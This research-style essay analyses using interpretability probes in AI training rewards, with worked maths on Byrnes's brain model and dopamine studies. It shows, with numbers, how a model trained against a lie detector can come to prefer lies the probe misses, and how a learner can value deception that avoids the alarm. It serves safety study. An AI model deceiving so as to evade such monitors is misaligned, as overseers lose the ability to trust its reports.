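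Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study the simplest learning rule for such a choice. Each response $a$ has a logit $z_a$, a number that the softmax function turns into a probability $\pi(a)$, and each update is

$$z_a \leftarrow z_a + \eta\, \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ the average reward. Here $\bar r = 0.60 - 0.39 + 0.02 = 0.23$, so the first updates are proportional to

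- honest answer: 0.60 × (1 − 0.23) = +0.462
- flagged lie: 0.39 × (−1 − 0.23) = −0.480
- unflagged lie: 0.01 × (2 − 0.23) = +0.018

The unflagged lie has the highest reward, but its logit barely moves because it is so rare. The honest answer's logit rises much faster, so the unflagged lie's share of responses falls at first, to a low of about 0.15 percent. With a step size of 0.1, the honest answer's share peaks at about 99.7 percent after about 3,300 updates, and the probe would appear to have worked if training stopped there.

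But once the flagged lies are nearly gone, honest answers are so common that their reward is no longer better than average. After about 7,000 updates, the shares are roughly 98.9 percent honest answers, 0.1 percent flagged lies and 1 percent unflagged lies. The average reward is now 1.008, and the updates are proportional to −0.008, −0.002 and +0.010. The unflagged lie is only as common as it was at the start, but now its share is growing. It overtakes the honest answer about 650 updates later and eventually makes up almost all responses. Mei and colleagues prove that the response with the highest reward always comes to dominate under this rule, as long as its starting probability isn't zero.

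(These figures follow the exact average update. Real training estimates it from samples, and when the unflagged lie is at its rarest, most batches of a hundred responses won't contain one.)

### What a KL penalty changes

Developers often add a KL penalty of some weight $b$, which keeps the trained model close to the original. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a proof that the best policy is then

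$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/b}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $R$ the total reward. The original preferences survive, but the reward tilts them exponentially. Dividing the formula for the unflagged lie by the one for the honest answer gives their final odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{unflagged lie})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{0.01}{0.60}\, e^{(2-1)/b}$$

These pass 1 when $b$ falls below $1/\ln 60$, about 0.24. The final shares for a few values of $b$ are:

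| Penalty weight $b$ | Honest | Flagged lie | Unflagged lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 29% | almost 0% | 71% |

No weight on the KL penalty raises the honest answer much above 90 percent, because a strong penalty preserves lies that the probe detects and a weak one allows lies that it misses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for training with unreliable rewards. In its analysis, any KL penalty prevents a total collapse into bad answers, but as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the end point can come arbitrarily close to that collapse.

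More generally, if the honest answer starts with probability $p_H$ and the unflagged lie with $p_U$, and the lie earns $\Delta$ more, then the lie comes out ahead when

$$b < \frac{\Delta}{\ln(p_H / p_U)}$$

The threshold does not depend on the fine for a flagged lie. Raising that fine from 3 to 30 would nearly eliminate flagged lies but would not change the odds between the honest answer and the unflagged lie. Halving what an unflagged lie gains over honesty would halve the threshold.

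If a better probe made the unflagged lie a hundred times rarer at the start, the threshold would drop only from 0.24 to about 0.11, because it depends on the logarithm of that rarity. The effect on timing is larger. Without a KL penalty, the crossover in this example would come roughly 10,000 times later, which in practice could mean never. So people who call the reward route safer and people who call it slower could both be right about the same training run, depending on how long it lasts. The calculation also assumes that the probe keeps missing the same lies. If the activations drift and the probe becomes less accurate, unflagged lies become more common even if the reward does nothing to encourage them.

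### Reading something that the reward does not train

A designer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a model to correct its own hallucinations, using one probe to score its corrections and another to score its retractions. According to *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, the probes ran on a frozen copy. The score is then $g(h_{\theta_0}(y))$, where $\theta_0$ are the copy's parameters. The second term of the gradient is zero because changing $\theta$ does not change the copy's activations on a given $y$. Training can therefore change the score only by changing the output $y$, not by changing the model's internal representations.

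The drawback is that the score now depends only on the text. By Byrnes's definition this is a behaviorist reward, though its grader is unusually sophisticated. The copy may detect a false statement because it has the correct information, but it has no access to what the trained model was computing when it wrote the statement. If that model learned something in training and then lied about it, the copy might not detect the lie. The worked example also applies unchanged if the unflagged lie is taken to be text that the copy misreads.

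Byrnes favors keeping the readout inside the learner but having the reward train a different part. In *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (2026), he suggests that the brain does this. On this account, the reward trains only desires, and beliefs learn from prediction, so a reward that depends on beliefs does not directly change them in ways that hide them from the readout. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks this arrangement as the most favorable, followed by the frozen copy, the probe in the reward and the probe in the loss, but says it would probably be hard to build with language models. One reader of Byrnes's essay proposed applying the reward's updates only to the parameters responsible for desires, but admitted that it isn't clear such parameters exist.

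Byrnes later added a correction to his essay, about a learner that already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. If the learner happened to try the second plan, the reward would make it more likely next time, though the reward would not have created it. A plan that partly evades the alarm might also earn some reward and lead the learner to full evasion by steps. This is the same problem as the unflagged lie, so separating beliefs from desires doesn't remove it.

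### Using the score only to choose data

In the second of their two methods, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only before training. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the probe scored them. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model to favor the lowest-scoring response to each prompt over the highest-scoring one. Because the responses and their scores were fixed before training, the model could not lower a score by changing its activations or by producing new responses that the probe would miss. In a single run of each condition, the probes used for training held up somewhat better with this method than when the score was in the loss. Wehner and Fritz speculate that this is because gradients through a probe allow direct evasion.

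The probe's existing mistakes still get into the data. If 1 percent of responses are lies that the probe misses, about 5 percent of prompts will have at least one such lie among their five candidates. Whenever that lie gets the lowest score, training teaches the model to prefer it.

Activations can also help designers decide what to remove from a dataset. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* represents a change in a model's behavior and each training example as activation vectors, then looks for examples whose vectors point in the same direction as the change. It then edits the dataset and retrains the model to check whether those examples were responsible. Because this check depends on the retrained model's behavior, it would show if comparing activations had picked out the wrong examples.

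This protection comes from using the scores only once. If designers have the trained model write new responses, score those and train again, each round favors whatever the probe missed in the round before. With enough rounds, choosing data this way becomes a slow form of reinforcement learning on the probe's score.

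## Thought assessors and rewards computed from a thought

Byrnes's proposal to let a reward train desires and leave beliefs alone comes from his model of the human brain, which divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the two as a learner and a teacher inside the same brain.

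Not everyone accepts this division. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes writes that most evolutionary psychologists would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it contains innate modules. Experiments provide evidence about parts of the model, but the model as a whole is a hypothesis.

### From a thought to a reward

Suppose someone thinks of ordering a cake. The cortex generates this thought, where "thought" means everything the cortex is doing at that moment, including what the person sees, remembers and plans. The senses and existing knowledge limit which thoughts the cortex can generate. For example, a person looking at an empty desk can imagine a cake on it but can't make themselves see one there.

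Each thought assessor then forecasts one innate signal from the thought, such as salivation, goosebumps or crying. The assessors are small learned predictors, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them. One forecasts valence, Byrnes's word for how good or bad the brain rates a thought overall, and its forecast corresponds to the value prediction in reinforcement learning. An assessor can use any activity in the cortex as input, so the neurons that represent cake can make a person's mouth water when there is no cake in the room.

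The steering subsystem can't interpret the thought itself. It receives these forecasts, such as "sweet taste likely, eating likely, valence high", and combines them with signals from the body and from its own simple senses. It often passes the valence forecast on unchanged, but it can override it. If the person feels sick, hardwired circuits combine "eating likely" with the nausea and make the thought unpleasant, even though the cake won't arrive until next week.

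A thought with positive valence grows stronger, and can then move muscles and bring up further thoughts. A thought with negative valence disappears and the cortex produces another. Going to the gym and going to a café are thoughts that use many of the same neurons, so the brain compares them mainly by thinking of one and then the other. (The person who feels sick may still order the cake, perhaps after a thought about being someone who plans ahead, which has a valence of its own.)

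Later events correct the assessors. Suppose they forecast mild pleasure and the first bite is delicious. Taste circuits in the brainstem respond more strongly than forecast, and the difference trains each assessor to make a higher forecast when a similar thought recurs. This rule is crude because it credits whatever thought is active at the time, even one unrelated to the outcome, so someone who wins a prize may credit their lucky underwear.

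In the earlier notation, the cortex's activity is $h$, and the assessors and hardwired circuits together are the readout $g$. The labels used to train this readout come from the steering subsystem's own signals, not from people.

### Why daydreams do not take over

If a thought alone can bring a reward, we need to explain why people don't just sit and imagine cake. One reader of Byrnes's work pointed out that vividly imagining a cake probably activates the idea of eating it more than finding a cash machine on a map does, even though finding the machine is a step toward buying the ingredients.

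Byrnes answers that the cortex must contain some signal that separates fantasies from workable plans, since people can tell the two apart. The valence assessor learns early in life to use that signal, because plans lead to real rewards more reliably than fantasies do. It forecasts a little reward for an idle thought about cake, more for a thought about how to get some, and still more for a decision to go. Each step toward action raises the valence, so thoughts tend to move toward action. Fantasies keep some appeal because they sometimes lead to plans.

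Another reader asked why the mind doesn't just move from one pleasant topic to the next, such as from cake to lying under a heavy blanket, and never get anything done. Byrnes thinks most of the pleasure of a blanket comes from getting under it, and few experiences are pleasant enough to hold anyone's attention for long.

Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this step and doesn't know what marks a thought as more real in the brain. The answer also depends on later events to correct the forecasts. That works for cake, because imagining it never delivers the taste. It works less well when the thought itself triggers an innate reward, as he grants fantasies often do. In *Reward Function Design*, he guesses that some people turn their attention ten thousand times a day to how others see them, and get a little reward each time. No later event shows those forecasts to be wrong, because the reward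 did arrive. On this account, daydreams about admiration ought to be harder to give up than daydreams about food.

### How an innate circuit can respond to a learned idea

Salivation is easier to explain than compassion because the taste buds eventually supply the right answer. People can feel bad on hearing that a friend in another country is suffering. The cortex had to learn every idea involved, and it stores them without labels, as something like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes build the steering subsystem's circuits, but they can't specify which neurons will one day represent this friend. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

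Fear of spiders illustrates the first half of it. The brainstem has a crude detector for skittering things, which can also respond to a centipede and may miss a motionless spider. When the detector fires, the person tenses up and looks at the spider. An assessor learns to forecast the tension from whatever the cortex is representing, and after that the words "there's a spider behind you" are enough to make the person tense up. The shift of attention matters because otherwise someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared would learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that this assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, and that the rest of the time it makes forecasts without learning from them.

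The assessor also has to come before the reward in the causal chain. If only the detector could produce the negative reward, a person could close their eyes and feel better, and would gradually learn that an unseen spider is harmless. The assessor's forecast can also trigger the innate reaction, so a spider still produces a real penalty when it is out of sight.

Nobody has an innate detector for another person's pain, so Byrnes proposes a route that goes through one's own feelings:

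1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of a person". An assessor learns to forecast this signal, so that the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.
2. A second assessor learns from the person's own experience that the conscious feeling of distress goes with an innate displeasure signal. It learns only while the person is attending to their own body.
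3. When the "person" signal comes on, attention leaves the body for a fraction of a second. The part of the cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about the friend. If the friend seems distressed, the representation of distress becomes active.
4. The second assessor forecasts displeasure, as it would for the person's own distress. But the "person" signal is on, so the steering subsystem treats the forecast as the friend's displeasure and issues a negative reward.

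According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, another innate variable marks the other person as friend or enemy. For an enemy, the reward changes sign, which produces spite. The reaction is stronger when the encounter matters more. The same circuit would also make a person want others to like them. Eye contact and a spoken "hey" trigger it strongly, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about them.

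The mechanism works only for feelings. If the friend is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem cannot use that information, because it has no innate signal for saxophones.

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, and feels fairly good about the moment of inattention. He calls the specific circuits for compassion and spite speculative, and oversimplified at best. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". One commenter on Byrnes's work could imagine the brain tracking and rewarding success at moving an object, but doubted that it has a similar system for caring about other people's mental states.

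### Concepts with no innate counterpart

An assessor needs a training signal, and in a brain, genes must be able to build a detector for that signal. A reader of Byrnes's work objected that the ground truth therefore can't be a learned concept, and asked how anyone would set up such a circuit for deception. Another agreed that this might be impossible, and suggested looking for good behavior simple enough to hardwire, perhaps cooperation with anything that resembles an agent.

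The objection seems right, and it matters because deception is among the things AI designers most want to detect. Thinking of a friend's suffering can trigger the innate signal for one's own displeasure, but there is no obvious equivalent signal for deception. Compassion might make a lie unpleasant if the liar pictures the person it will hurt, but it would not deter a lie that makes everyone feel better.

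Designers of an AI could supply labels that evolution could not. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers three ways to identify the concepts of human emotions inside a brain-like AI. The AI could have emotions of its own and identify the concepts the way the brain does, people could search its world model for the concepts and label them, or people could build that part of the model by hand. He leans toward searching. He thinks building by hand probably wouldn't work because the AI has to learn how emotions relate to everything else in the world, which is the hard part.

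Searching has practical problems too. A brain-like AI would have millions of entries to inspect, and they would change as it learned. People would have to keep pausing it to check them, while a less careful competitor let its own AI run at full speed.

If the labels exist and an assessor has learned from them, the designers have to decide whether it should keep learning. If it does, the AI will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it doesn't, the AI's concepts will keep changing, and what the assessor learned will stop meaning what it used to. Byrnes says both options feel unacceptable to him.

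An AI that reads people's feelings accurately could still learn the wrong goal from them. Byrnes expects that compassion alone would lead a powerful AI to do something like strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes that a counterpart of pride, including pride in respecting what people want, would prevent this.

### Desire as a function of belief

People can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. Byrnes thinks the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. As a deliberately simplified model, he treats desire as a linear function of belief:

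$$V = w \cdot b$$

Here $b$ lists how active each concept is in the current thought, $w$ holds the value that the brain has learned for each concept, and $V$ is the valence forecast. A standard rule for learning such a function from a reward $r$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + a\,(r - V)\,b$$

where $a$ is the learning rate. The rule changes $w$ and leaves $b$ alone. The concepts behind $b$ change by a separate process, which learns from how well they predict the world.

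Suppose $b$ has two entries, "friend" and "suffering", and both concepts start with a value of zero. Someone learns that a friend is suffering, so $b = (1, 1)$, and the innate circuit issues a reward of −1. The forecast was 0, so the error is −1. With $a = 0.5$,

$$w = (0, 0) + 0.5 \times (-1) \times (1, 1) = (-0.5,\ -0.5)$$

The same thought now scores −1, which is correct, and the person still believes that the friend is suffering. But the rule has divided the −1 equally between the two concepts, so the thought of the friend being well, $b = (1, 0)$, scores −0.5 although nothing is wrong. If that thought brings a reward of 0, the error is +0.5 and the value of "friend" rises to −0.25. As the two experiences alternate, the value of "friend" moves a quarter of the way to 0 each round, reaching about −0.02 after ten rounds, and the value of "suffering" approaches −1.

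This correction happens only if the person keeps thinking about the friend, and a score of −0.5 discourages that. People sometimes avoid thinking about those whose suffering upsets them.

A linear function can't represent every desire. Suffering might bring a reward of −1 when it is a friend's and +1 when it is an enemy's, while friends and enemies who are well bring no reward. The concept "suffering" would then need a different value in each thought. Byrnes replies in *Valence & Normativity* (2023, partly rewritten in June 2026) that only the learned forecast is roughly linear. Innate circuits can override it, and he thinks they do when people enjoy an enemy's defeat. He also allows compound concepts, such as an enemy as the target of righteous anger, to have values of their own. One reader found this unconvincing because Byrnes seemed to be inventing concepts after the fact to fit the model.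 The argument about readouts needs only a reward that trains $w$ and not $b$, so it doesn't depend on linearity.

### Does the loop close?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, warned in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes quotes the warning in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and fully agrees with it as applied to language models. He thinks the brain avoids the most obvious form of the problem because a readout of $b$ affects the reward, and the reward changes $w$, but nothing in that chain directly changes $b$.

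In the example of the friend, a network could get rid of the −1 by representing suffering with a pattern that the assessor doesn't recognize. Differentiating through the readout pushes the network toward such patterns. The rule for $w$ can't do this, and predictive learning doesn't favor such patterns either, because the existing concept already predicts the friend's behavior well enough.

Byrnes says the argument holds for any kind of readout. It could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who pause the AI after every step, study its activations for a week and then score them for scheming from 0 to 10.

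One commenter suggested that the brain's readout might instead be robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many other things. Byrnes replied that this would protect the model but not its connection to desire. A person can know that someone is angry with them without having the usual gut reaction.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added the correction about a learner that already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. We can use the same arithmetic here, with the entries of $b$ now standing for "deceive" and "set off the alarm", both again starting with a value of zero. As in the earlier example of lies, a detected lie earns −1 and an undetected lie earns 2. The learner first tries the detected lie, $b = (1, 1)$, which leaves $w$ at $(-0.5, -0.5)$. The undetected lie, $b = (1, 0)$, now scores −0.5 although the learner has never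 tried it, so at first the penalty discourages both.

But if the learner tells the undetected lie anyway, the error is 2.5 and the value of "deceive" rises to 0.75. With more experience of both lies, the values approach 2 for deceiving and −3 for setting off the alarm. The learner now assigns a positive value to deception and a negative value to getting caught, though its beliefs have not changed in a way that would hide them from the readout.

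Byrnes still considers this arrangement much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model. Its protection depends on how rarely undetected plans turn up by chance. A capable learner would probably form the concept "set off the alarm" anyway, because alarms have consequences that it needs to predict. Once the values are near 2 and −3, planning will favor deceptions that avoid the alarm, so the learner no longer has to find them by chance. Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what a learner pays attention to and tries to find out.

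### Setting a value by hand

Designers could skip the reward and edit $w$ themselves. Byrnes proposes this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), using the example of a person who comes to value the moon after their greatest hero says it is wonderful. The person then gazes at the moon, perhaps collects moon-themed trading cards, and would try to stop a villain from blowing it up. Byrnes suggests making an AI value human flourishing in the same way. The designers would let the AI learn about the world and find the activations that represent the concept, for instance by checking which neurons respond when people in videos say "human flourishing". Then they would give the concept an extremely high value and perhaps set every other value to zero.

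The designers use the readout only once, so the AI doesn't get repeated rewards for evading it. But they might pick the wrong activations, such as those for a person saying "human flourishing" in a video. If the AI values nothing else, it may neglect to recharge its batteries. It would probably have to learn to value useful habits for their own sake, and those values could later compete with flourishing. Its concept of flourishing might also become incoherent as it learned more about the world. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved these problems, and says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future.

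Further learning could undo the edit as well. If the designers set the value to 10 and the thought of flourishing brings no reward, the rule above cuts the value to 5 in one step. To prevent this, they would have to freeze the value or supply a reward that matches it.

Byrnes thinks the AI would not convince itself that humans were flourishing when they weren't, because it would judge any plan to deceive itself by the values it has now. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not want to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it. A commenter on Byrnes's plan replied that humans deceive themselves all the time.

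Byrnes also explains why he didn't choose a concept like "I am being helpful". Without very good tools for reading the AI's mind, designers could find the activations for that concept only while the AI was being sincerely helpful. They can't tell from its actions whether it is sincere, since it might be pretending. But they can look for the concept of flourishing while the AI watches people.

### Could a language model keep beliefs and desires apart?

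Byrnes regards brains and language models as profoundly different algorithms, and warns against extrapolating from one to the other. A language model has no known boundary between the parameters that store its beliefs and those that determine its goals, and ordinary training can change all of them at once.

The reader of Byrnes's essay who proposed updating only the parameters for desires suggested doing it with gradient routing, a technique for controlling which parameters a given training signal can change. If $\theta_B$ are the parameters for beliefs and $\theta_D$ those for desires, a reward $J$ that includes the readout would produce the updates

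$$\theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_D} J, \qquad \theta_B \leftarrow \theta_B$$

while $\theta_B$ would learn only from predicting text. The reader didn't know how to create such parameters without making the model less capable. Designers might have to impose the division during the model's first stage of training, or they might be able to find it afterwards. Training might also undermine the readout by some more roundabout path.

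Suppose designers freeze the lower half of a model's layers, run the probe there, and let the reward train only the upper half. For any fixed text, training can't change the probe's input. But the decision to lie might form in the upper half, which the probe doesn't cover. In Byrnes's model of the brain, a plan is itself a thought, so the assessors receive it along with everything else. For the probe to receive a language model's plans, the model would have to form them in the frozen layers, and freezing those layers doesn't ensure that.

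Another commenter described a method that leaves all the model's weights unchanged. An automated process improves the model's written instructions by trial and error, and people read the final version to see what was learned. They can then accept it, edit it, or change the training setup and start again. Because they give no feedback on safety until the run is over, the process does not reward hiding anything from them. The commenter thinks people can probably understand such instructions as well as today's models can, if the instructions stay in English, but that this may not hold for much more capable models.

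## What experiments on brains show

Byrnes's model needs some signal in the brain to train the valence assessor, and neuroscientists have had a candidate, dopamine, since the 1990s. Dopamine neurons in two neighboring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, send much of their output to the striatum, which is part of his learning subsystem. If dopamine carries the error of a single value forecast, it could train the valence assessor. The other thought assessors would need separate errors, one for each signal they forecast.

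### Dopamine as a prediction error

Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in awake monkeys. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that their firing reports the reward prediction error, which the can-collecting robot also learns from:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and a light comes on at unpredictable moments shortly before the juice. An untrained monkey has not learned that juice follows the light, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. After training, the light raises the forecast from 0 to 1, so the error is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice, which is now expected. If the juice does not come, the error is −1.

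Dopamine neurons roughly signal errors in reward prediction. As Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) summarize in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, they fire a burst when a reward or cue is better than expected, hardly respond when it is as good as expected, and pause briefly when it is worse. However, *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* mentions a monkey study in which 12 percent of the neurons still responded to rewards that the animal could fully predict. Early researchers also had to infer from electrical signals which cells were dopamine neurons. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), Naoshige Uchida's laboratory later strengthened the evidence for the prediction-error hypothesis by making dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so that it could tell them apart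 from their neighbors.

### Dopamine and advance information

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka wanted to know whether the same neurons that respond to an external reward like juice also respond to the prospect of finding something out. They showed two monkeys a pair of colored targets and let them choose one by looking at it. One color brought up a symbol that revealed whether a big or a small drink of water was coming, while the other brought up a symbol that carried no information. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever color the monkey had chosen. One monkey chose the informative color about 80 percent of the time, and the other nearly always.

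The warning may have helped the monkeys get their mouths ready for the water. A second version therefore showed an informative symbol before the drink in every trial, and the monkeys could choose only whether to learn the outcome right away or a little later. They chose to learn it right away, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colors, the monkeys switched their choice of color.

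The researchers recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons during the first version. The typical neuron became more active when only the informative color was offered than when only the other color was, although the expected amount of water was the same. On days when the monkey with the weaker preference chose information more often, its neurons' responses to the two colors also differed more (correlation 0.44).

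The meaningless symbol is a small version of the noisy television. Either color leads to one of two symbols with equal probability, so a curiosity bonus for prediction error would be $-\log(1/2)$, or about 0.7, for both. The monkeys wanted to know about the water, not just to see a symbol they couldn't predict.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say their data don't settle whether the brain rewards a drop in uncertainty, which would be a reward on an internal state. A monkey could also prefer the informative color because it especially likes seeing the big-drink symbol. Suppose it likes that symbol at 1.0, the small-drink symbol at 0.2 and a meaningless symbol at 0.5. The informative color is then worth 0.6 on average and the other color 0.5, even without any reward for knowledge. *To know or not to know* (2024), a review of later work, reports that people and monkeys want information more when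 they are more uncertain. That fits a reward for resolving uncertainty, though a wider spread of possible drinks would also magnify the effect of especially liking the best symbol.

*The value of what's to come*, a brain-scan study of people, offers a third explanation, that looking forward to a reward is itself pleasant and early news lets the pleasure begin. Activity in the dopamine regions tracked changes in the expected pleasure of anticipation. This explanation is the closest to Byrnes's, because the reward depends on what the person is thinking about while they wait.

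### One error or many?

Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, examined whether dopamine neurons differ in what they respond to. Twenty mice ran through a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and got water for turning toward the side with more towers. They chose correctly on 78 percent of trials. The researchers imaged 303 dopamine neurons through an implanted lens. While the mice were still running, 45 percent of these neurons responded to movement, 30 percent to position in the corridor and 25 percent to the towers, with some responding to more than one. A statistical analysis sorted the neurons into five clusters, each responding most strongly to a different variable, and neurons in the same cluster tended to lie near each other.

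At the end of the corridor, however, 77 percent of the neurons responded to the outcome, usually more strongly to water than to its absence. The response to water was larger after a hard trial or a previous failure, when the mouse had less reason to expect it, and this held in four of the five clusters.

This only slightly supports the idea of hundreds of thought assessors. A neuron that fires more when the mouse runs fast isn't necessarily signaling an error in a prediction of speed. To show that it is, an experiment would have to make the speed predictable and find that the response shrinks. Engelhard and colleagues leave open what the specialized signals are for. The signals might reinforce whatever activity they accompany, or just make the movement more vigorous. The shared response to water is what we would expect from a single value error.

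Punishment provides a better test, because an assessor that forecasts pain should learn from a different error than one that forecasts pleasure. In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) gave monkeys drinks or puffs of air to the face and found that only some dopamine neurons behaved as a value signal should. But Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, let a single odor predict both a reward and a punishment, and the response of mouse neurons to the odor reflected the two combined. That counts against separate errors for separate outcomes, at least in the part of the midbrain they studied. (It was also true only where rewards were scarce. Where they were plentiful, a brief burst of excitation after the punishment masked the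 pattern.)

In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. Animals still learned associations between the cue and that particular reward, unless the researchers silenced dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue. This result is hard to explain if dopamine signals only value, and Seitz and colleagues conclude that it is a general teaching signal. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that the neurons fire differently depending on which part of the striatum they connect to.

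Different parts of the striatum could therefore receive different training signals, as Byrnes's model requires. None of these experiments identified an innate signal, such as the one for salivation, and then found a corresponding dopamine error. His assessors might also learn from signals other than dopamine, in which case these recordings would provide little evidence for or against them.

### Predicting forward or looking back

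Other researchers dispute the prediction error itself. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn mainly by looking back. A forward learner asks how often sugar follows a tone. A backward learner waits for sugar and asks how often a tone came before it, and whether that is more often than chance. Bayes' rule converts one answer into the other:

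$$P(\text{sugar} \mid \text{tone}) = \frac{P(\text{tone} \mid \text{sugar})\, P(\text{sugar})}{P(\text{tone})}$$

On this account, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

The two proportions usually rise and fall together, but they can differ. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a drop of sugar follows each time, so both proportions are 100 percent. If 30 more drops then come without a tone, sugar has still followed every tone, but a tone came before only 10 of the 40 drops, or 25 percent. If instead the tone sounds ten more times without sugar, sugar has followed only half of the tones, but a tone still came before every drop.

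Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in which the two theories disagree, using a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of seven or eight mice at a time. They chose this part of the striatum because the evidence for prediction errors was strongest there. All eleven came out in favor of the backward account. Some of them were:

| Situation | What a prediction error should do | What dopamine did |
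|---|---|---|
| Mice taste sugar water for the first time, at random moments | The response to each drop shrinks slightly with experience | It grew in all eight mice |
| A drop comes after an unusually long wait | A smaller response than after a short wait | A larger one |
| The delay between tone and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone falls | No significant change |
| The sugar stops coming | The response to the tone falls to zero as licking stops | It stayed positive well after licking stopped |
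| A second tone sounds during the wait for the first tone's sugar | A negative response | A positive one, though weaker |
| A laser suppresses dopamine neurons from the second of two cues until the sugar | No learning | Every mouse learned |

The response to the tone also fell faster when the researchers added unannounced sugar than when they stopped the sugar, as you would expect from the made-up numbers above.

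The same theory reproduces the classic dopamine results in simulation, so those results don't favor either side. The standard theory's prediction errors depend on which situations the animal treats as different states, which nobody can observe. Jeong and colleagues accept that some other set of states might reconcile the standard theory with their results, but they object that this flexibility makes it unfalsifiable. The standard theory also predicts that the dopamine response gradually shifts from the reward back to the cue. They looked for this shift and did not see it, though Amo and colleagues reported one that same year.

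Qian and colleagues then designed an experiment to separate the two theories. If animals only look back, any extra reward without the tone should weaken the tone's association with reward, whether or not another cue announces it. If they look forward, unannounced rewards should weaken it more, because the animal comes to expect rewards all the time and the tone adds less to that expectation. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards do weaken it more. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls their conclusion premature, because an animal may treat two cues that come before the same reward partly as one cue. An announced reward would then still be evidence that "some cue" comes first. This could well be true, but it gives the backward theory some of the same flexibility that its supporters object to in the forward one.

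There is further evidence on both sides. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount animals learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Animals given twenty times as many trials in the same total time learned no more. Standard prediction-error models learn a fixed amount per trial, although one could add a rule that scales the learning rate. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that dopamine responds to changes in the relationship between a specific cue and a specific reward. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, link dopamine to what the animal infers about its situation, which would make the signal depend on beliefs as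 well as events.

Whether the brain learns by a forward or a backward rule matters for Byrnes's explanation of compassion. Under a forward rule, a forecast weakens every time nothing follows it, so his explanation requires the brain to pause the learning when no other person is present. A backward association changes only when a reward arrives, so it might last without a pause. This is speculative, and the mouse results are a reason not to rely on it, because the mice stopped licking even though their dopamine kept responding to the tone.

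### Rewarding a neuron's activity

In all these experiments, the brain computes its own reward. Experimenters can instead measure neural activity and give food based on the measurement, which is the biological counterpart of using a probe in a learning agent's reward. In 1969, Eberhard Fetz fed monkeys when a single neuron in the motor cortex fired faster, and the monkeys learned to raise its firing rate.

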